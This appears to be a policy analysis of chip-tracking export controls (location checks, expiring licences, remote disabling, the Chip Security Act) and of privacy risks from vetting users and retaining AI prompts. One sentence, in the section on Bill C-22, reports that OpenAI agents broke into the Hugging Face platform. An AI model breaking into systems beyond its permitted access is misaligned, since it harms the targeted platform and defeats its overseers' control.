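Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 1 millisecond rules Shenzhen out, unless somebody has copied the chip's key. In that case, a small device near the server can answer while the chip runs in another country.

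Even a very fast reply may not show which country the chip is in. A circle with a 100 km radius around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. A second landmark server can narrow the area. If two servers 250 km apart both get a reply within 1 millisecond, the chip must be where their circles of 150 km radius overlap, an area 50 km wide and about 166 km long.

A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or nearby on a congested line. Signing also takes time. If a chip needs 4 milliseconds to sign, the check can show only that it is within about 600 km of the server, even if both are in the same building. The operator could subtract the 4 milliseconds, but then anyone who made the chip sign faster could make it appear somewhat closer than it is.

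A smuggler with a direct fibre line could defeat a location check that assumes a chip is closer than the physical limit because ordinary internet traffic takes detours. For example, if the operator treats a reply within 20 milliseconds as proof that the chip is within 1,000 km, the smuggler could pass from 2,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald warn about this use of private fibre and about intruders who take over a landmark and falsify its measurements. They recommend registering each chip at a stated location and placing many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely.

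A location check also cannot show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia through the cloud, the chip stays where the exporter said it would be. The check works only after somebody has installed the chip and connected it to a network, so it would not detect a theft from a warehouse until the chip failed to report.

Despite these gaps, Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and think companies could introduce it in about a year. They put the cost at under $1 million for the chip's software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. A rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100 chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious, rating the method as highly feasible but fairly imprecise and two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald want stronger export enforcement, so the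 weaknesses they list are more persuasive than their high rating. They also analyzed only designs, which is no substitute for having outsiders try to break a working system.

### Licences that expire

A chip that fails a location check keeps running. Under offline licensing, it would stop unless somebody renewed its permission:

1. A licensing authority signs a licence that names one chip and allows it, say, 30 days of use.
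2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which does not need an internet connection.
3. The chip checks the signature and starts counting down.
4. When the time runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new licence.

The authority that holds the signing key could be the manufacturer, a government or several organisations that must all agree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for this kind of remote enforcement. If someone diverted a batch of chips, the authority could cut off the signal the chips depended on, and the prospect of losing the chips would discourage diversion.

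The scheme fails if the owner can reset the countdown or reinstall old software that has no licence check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* found that the H100 appears to protect against reinstalling old software, but probably not securely enough. Reliable controls may therefore require new chips, and would do little about the ones already sold.

### Remote disabling

With remote disabling, often called a kill switch, the chip works until somebody tells it to stop:

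1. An authority decides that a chip is in the wrong hands and signs a command to shut it down.
2. The command travels to the chip over a network.
3. The chip checks the signature and stops.

With remote disabling, the authority again holds the key, but it can shut down a chip at once instead of waiting for a licence to expire. Used alone, this method is least reliable against the people it is meant to stop, because a smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet and block the shutdown command. A hospital that keeps its servers online would still receive it.

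| | Location check | Expiring licence | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the important key | The chip, with the manufacturer vouching for it | The licensing authority | The authority that sends commands |
| What happens if contact is lost | The chip keeps working, but its silence is suspicious | The chip stops when the licence runs out | The chip keeps working |
| What a thief could do with the key | Fake the location of a chip | Keep smuggled chips running | Shut down other people's chips |

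Designers can also combine the methods. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a chip could work out its own location and restrict itself in a place subject to export controls. This location check would do more than report where the chip is, so anyone who could falsify the measurement could also stop the chip.

### Nvidia's objection

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, set out the company's position in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in kill switch would be a "gift to hackers" and a single point of failure, using the Clipper chip as his main historical example. He compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides the buyer shouldn't be driving.

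Nvidia's argument against remote disabling is a good one, because a flaw built into silicon can be impossible to repair, and whoever found it could attack chips in many countries. The comparison to the Clipper chip fits less well than Nvidia suggests. Clipper's best-known flaw only let callers evade government wiretaps, and an equivalent flaw in an AI chip would let smugglers evade remote disabling.

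Nvidia also lists products that contain its processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic systems and game consoles. The proposals before Congress concern the most powerful AI chips, so remotely disabling those would not stop a game console, but it could stop a data centre that a hospital relies on.

The post says little about chips that only report their location. It distinguishes "optional software features, controlled by the user" from controls fixed in hardware, but a location check can be compulsory and still leave the owner in full control of the chip.

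Nvidia also had commercial reasons for its position. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for looser export controls, and in 2025 the company led a lobbying campaign that removed another chip measure from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Buyers abroad may also prefer a competitor's chip if Washington can switch off Nvidia's. This commercial interest gives Nvidia a reason to treat every form of tracking as a kill switch, though it doesn't make the security argument wrong.

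### China and the H20

Chinese officials had raised the same fear shortly before the post appeared. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for Chinese data centres, within American export limits. After Washington lifted a restriction on its sale, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a back door, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. The regulator alleged that a back door could shut the chip down remotely and demanded documents about it, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*. Nvidia denied that the chip had one.

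China stands to gain from suspicion of American chips because it helps Chinese manufacturers. But the episode supports Nvidia's point about trust. Nvidia had to deny that its chips have a kill switch even though no law required one, and the denial would be harder to believe if a law did.

Supporters of location checks reply that timing a chip's response gives nobody control over it. A landmark server can confirm that a chip is within 150 km, but it cannot read the customer's data, slow the chip or turn it off. That is correct if the check does nothing else, but a Chinese buyer would still have to trust that a later software update would not add other functions. The reply is therefore most convincing when outsiders can inspect the code and the owner decides when to install updates.

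### What one failure could reach

The encryption engineers' premise is that one failure in a shared system affects every user. To apply this to chips, suppose a million chips of the same type are in use around the world.

An attacker who stole the command key for remote disabling could stop every chip that was online. An attacker who found a flaw in the part of the chip that checks commands could do so without the key. Designers could reduce the danger by making each command name one chip, limiting the number of commands per day and requiring several organisations to sign. These limits help against a stolen key, but an attacker who exploited a flaw in the checking circuit might bypass all of them.

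With expiring licences, the more likely disaster is that nobody can renew. Suppose the million chips have 30-day licences that run out on different days, and an attack takes the licensing authority offline for three days. If owners renew at the last moment, about 100,000 chips stop. If they renew when ten days are left, none stop. The drawback of this safety margin is that a smuggler whose renewal the authority refuses can keep using the chip for another 10 to 30 days. A thief with the signing key could license smuggled chips, which would defeat the policy but leave honest owners' chips running.

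A flaw in a read-only location check could reveal where the million chips are, which a foreign military would like to know, or produce false readings that send inspectors to an innocent company, but it cannot stop any of the chips from working. A malicious update to the reporting software could do wider damage, since the software runs on every server. These risks are much smaller than those of remote disabling, and owners can remove faulty software more easily than a faulty circuit.

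The difference between location checks and remote disabling also matters to allies. When the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, a foreign hospital could have switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A location check would not affect that fallback, but if the US government could also disable the chips, the fallback would depend on the same government that took the models offline.

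### Checks that need nothing in the chip

Some checks add nothing to the chip, so they avoid the shared-system problem. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Commerce Department's BIS could pick chips at random by serial number and have their owners send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had gone to China would probably not get back in time.

Requesting a small random sample of chips can reveal whether an owner has diverted many of them. If the owner has secretly moved 10% of its chips, a request for 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip. The disruption would be modest, since data centres already replace chips that break. In one group of 1,056 chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

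Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise fake chips, and BIS would need a register of owners, which it does not have. This method also verifies a chip's location only occasionally. It might be sensible to use location checks for continuous monitoring, and to send inspectors or ask owners to present their chips when a reading looks wrong.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would make exporters verify where advanced AI chips are. According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the bill would give companies 180 days to equip chips with location verification and require them to tell the Commerce Department about diversion or tampering. It would also set up a later programme of stronger protections. That programme is the part most likely to worry Nvidia, because a location requirement could lead to controls that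 restrict the chip.

Later drafts allowed more ways to comply. In July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) accepted on-site audits, certifications by American companies that kept control of the chips, or timed replies to a landmark server. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. In June, Huizenga (2026) proposed an amendment to the defence bill under which Commerce would first conduct a study to identify mechanisms that could reliably detect diversion.

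The industry has disagreed about whether the technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. Shipment-tracking companies backed the bill in June, according to Perlo's *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (2026), though they would presumably gain business from it.

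By early December the act was close to passing. On 8 December a House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote on it the same week. The bill would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, so whether it passes does not depend on location checks alone. As of 9 December the bill was not law.

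### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia has meanwhile built much of what the act calls for. In December 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, which data centres install themselves. Nvidia said the software could read information from chips but could not change how they worked, and repeated that its chips had no kill switch.

The service runs a small program on each server to collect readings such as temperature and power use. Nvidia has published the program's source code, so customers can see what it collects. To prove its identity, the chip signs measurements with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia, and Nvidia's servers check them. The location estimate also uses communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

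On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" companies (newer firms that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Customers can use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where the chips are. It covers more than 100,000 chips. The software is no longer optional for these customers, so Nvidia has given up part of the distinction it drew in 2025, but it still refuses to build a kill switch.

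The software has two large gaps. Its signed identity checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on older Hopper chips such as the H100 and H20. A smuggler can also choose not to run the program. If a registered chip stopped reporting, Nvidia would have a reason to investigate, but the chip would keep working. Nvidia has declined to say whether the service can prevent smuggling.

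## Identity checks, stored prompts and state demands for them

Developers decide whether to trust a user by checking the user's identity and then monitoring what they do. This produces stored records of passports, company papers, prompts and answers, which thieves can steal and courts and governments can demand. A trusted-access programme therefore reduces the risk of misuse but creates a privacy risk for the people it vets.

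### What vetted users hand over

Individuals who apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program need a physical photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. In-house teams seeking Red Team Access also name their leader and give their approximate size. An intruder who obtained these files would learn who can use the strongest hacking models, and therefore whom to impersonate or bribe.

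Companies that collect ID often lose control of it through a contractor. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said that intruders who breached a customer-service contractor might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted to settle disputes about their age. Users can change a stolen password in a minute, but they need weeks to replace a passport and can't change the face shown in the photo.

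For a security firm, the stored prompts may be more dangerous than the ID. Suppose a firm tests hospitals' systems and uses Claude to confirm each flaw it finds. Its prompts contain the client's code and the fault, and the answers may contain a working exploit. If the firm finds 10 flaws a month and its clients patch half of the open ones every three months, the value of the log to a thief depends on how long Anthropic keeps it:

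| Prompts kept for | Flaws in the log | Flaws still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | about 9 |
| 12 months | 120 | about 41 |

Shorter retention cuts the number of usable flaws by almost four-fifths, but it cannot protect the newest ones, which are the least likely to have a patch.

### Mandatory retention and zero-retention customers

The programme's retention rule helps Anthropic monitor misuse. An attacker can split an operation into requests that each look innocent, and a reviewer may need the history of requests to recognise the operation.

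This rule conflicts with zero data retention, which some business customers use for confidential work. Under zero data retention, Anthropic stores prompts and answers only where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse, though it still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. In July 2026, Anthropic told these customers they could join the programme by opening a separate workspace with retention turned on. A bank could then keep its ordinary work under zero data retention, but Anthropic would store the prompts about the bank's own weaknesses.

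Anthropic also required businesses using its strongest models to let it retain their data. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a longer period, according to its privacy guidance. Companies objected that the policy made it hard to use the models with sensitive information, and Anthropic began to relax it in September, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Organisations with an exemption can now use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for their own internal work. Companies that use the programme's models to build defensive products for customers must still accept retention.

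### How a state obtains prompts

Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 describes most of the routes available to American authorities.

| Route | Who approves it | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Often a prosecutor or agency, with no judge beforehand | Name, email address and other basic account details |
| Search warrant | A judge | Prompts and answers |
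| National security letter | Usually a senior FBI official | Limited information about a user's identity |
| Foreign intelligence order | A special court, which for some surveillance of foreigners approves only the general rules | Account details or content |
| Emergency request | The company | Data it believes will help prevent death or serious injury |

An agency that is still seeking a warrant can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, so that the user cannot delete it first. Anthropic notifies users about demands for their data unless it believes the law forbids this or the situation is an emergency.

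The number of requests is growing quickly. The figures below come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025 and, for 2026, from its *Trust & transparency*.

| Requests to OpenAI | Account details | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic gets far fewer requests. It received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it met both of the requests it received for content and seven of the 20 for account details. American companies are allowed to report national security demands only in broad ranges. Anthropic's figure for 2024 is "0-99", so the public cannot tell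 whether it received any.

These counts exclude the reports companies make without a government request, which are far more numerous. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it.

Other reporting is only nominally voluntary. Anthropic also agreed to report malicious activity to the government in order to get its models back online in June, according to DW. If those reports include prompts, officials will receive them without the warrant they would otherwise need.

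### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also make a company keep records that it would otherwise have deleted. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted the logs as evidence. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, but the order required it to keep those of ordinary users around the world, almost none of whom were involved in the lawsuit. The duty to save new logs ended that September.

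The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts. For everyone else, it showed that a court can override a promise to delete data. Anthropic's 30-day rule also has an exception for court orders. OpenAI (2026) has since published a procedure for civil subpoenas under which, where the law allows, it tells users before disclosing their data.

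### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but chose not to tell the police, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI reported the shooter's messages only after the attack, according to The Logic. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, asked the federal government to set minimum thresholds for reporting threats. In September the province's attorney general sought a change to the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

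OpenAI had the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages and had judged them bad enough for a ban, but decided not to report them, so longer retention would not have fixed the main failure. The shooter also had a second account that evaded detection, according to Freezenet's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting Was Tragic*, a commentary critical of new surveillance.

A duty to report every suspicion would overwhelm the police. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning an attack. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 would send the police about 10,000 false reports. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, called such a duty "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). A narrower rule, covering only threats that name a target or a date, would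 produce fewer false reports but miss attackers who mention neither.

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. The bill would require chatbot services to intervene in crises, according to DLA Piper (2026), and to be open about their thresholds for reporting them, according to To Do Canada. Publishing a threshold would at least let outsiders judge before an attack whether it was sensible. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* objects that fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police. This worry is realistic because a company could be fined for missing a threat, while a false report would mostly harm the user.

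### Whether Canada's lawful-access bill covers AI

Canada's Bill C-22 is broad enough to cover AI services. The version the House passed in June defines an electronic service as any service that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information electronically (House of Commons of Canada, *Bill C-22*, 2026). A chatbot offered to people in Canada plainly qualifies. Government officials told senators that the bill could reach AI services (Geist, *Surveillance By Design*, 2026).

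The bill's powers would affect an AI company differently:

- **Account details.** A judge could order any company that serves the public to identify a user, if there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. A judge could also authorise police to request such details from a foreign company such as OpenAI. Neither power covers the prompts themselves.
- **Standing duties.** Cabinet's rules for "core providers" could also require them to keep metadata, meaning records such as when a user connected and from where. The public safety minister listed telephone, satellite and social media companies as core providers. AI services were not on that list, but cabinet could add them by regulation.
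- **Individual orders.** The minister could impose similar duties on a single AI company without adding the whole industry to the list.

C-22's metadata rules would let the government require companies to keep metadata for up to six months, according to Canada Regulatory Review. The rules could not require companies to keep the content of communications, under limits Geist (2026) quotes from the March version, so they would not create a store of prompts. Global News noted when the government introduced the bill that it would not require AI companies to report threats. The bill would confirm that police may act on information a company volunteers.

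The bill is back before the House of Commons with the Senate's amendments, which include a tighter definition of "systemic vulnerability". The Senate committee reviewing the bill kept mandatory metadata retention, and an attempt to reopen the question failed on a 6–6 vote, according to *Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026).

### Whether state access weakens security here

In *Bill C-22*, a speech from October, Senator Yuen Pau Woo argued that the government had not shown the bill's benefits to be worth the added security risk. Woo pointed to the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. *Federal Bill C-22 will facilitate cybertattacks on firms* (Lowey, 2026) reports that industry and internet experts also warned that the bill would make it easier for criminals to attack companies. The Government of Canada (2026) replies that the part of the bill on providers'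 capabilities gives police no new authority to obtain information and only ensures that providers can comply with existing legal orders.

The experts' warning applies most strongly to encrypted messages, where a company would have to build a way in. A hosted AI model has to process a prompt in readable form to answer it, and the developer usually keeps a readable copy. When police serve a warrant, staff can search an existing database. Thieves would want that database even if no government had ever asked for it. The danger to users therefore depends mostly on what the developer keeps, how long it keeps it and who can read it.

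A law could still make matters worse by requiring longer retention, by giving agencies a permanent connection that an intruder could use, or by forbidding designs that keep data out of the developer's reach. C-22 offers some protection against the last of these. A provider need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the provider supplied the encryption and can undo it. A hospital that alone held its key would probably be protected, though this would be less certain if Anthropic could use the key whenever it reviewed the logs.

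Monitoring catches misuse, but it is hard to tell how much of this depends on stored prompts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans on appeal. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it does not measure attacks prevented. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports of child abuse material, 12,614 came from matching uploads against known images, which a computer can do on arrival without storing the conversation.

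To detect coordinated campaigns, however, investigators have to compare accounts over time. In June OpenAI reported banning China-linked accounts that had tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, though according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, the campaign had achieved basically nothing. The need to detect such campaigns justifies keeping some prompts for a few weeks, especially from users with access to exploit writing, but it is a much weaker reason to keep everyone's prompts for years.

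### Designs that keep less

Anthropic's planned compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let customers store their logs in cloud infrastructure they control while Anthropic's systems check the logs for misuse. Customers could also hold the encryption keys and choose fully automated review, so no Anthropic employee would routinely read their prompts. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," Wells Fargo's security chief said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and offer eligible customers zero data retention while they waited.

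With this design, a thief who broke into Anthropic would not find every customer's logs in one place. Police would usually have to serve their demand on the bank, which could contest it. But some customers guard data less well than Anthropic does, and a dishonest customer might delete the evidence of its own misuse. Anthropic would need a way to detect missing or altered logs.

Developers can also store less. Anthropic's *API and data retention* sets storage rules for each feature, so a feature that works without saved conversations need not save them. Similarly, an identity-verification company could examine a passport, delete the image and send the developer only a confirmation and a reference number. The developer would then have no passport image to lose, but it could not re-examine the document if it later suspected a forgery.
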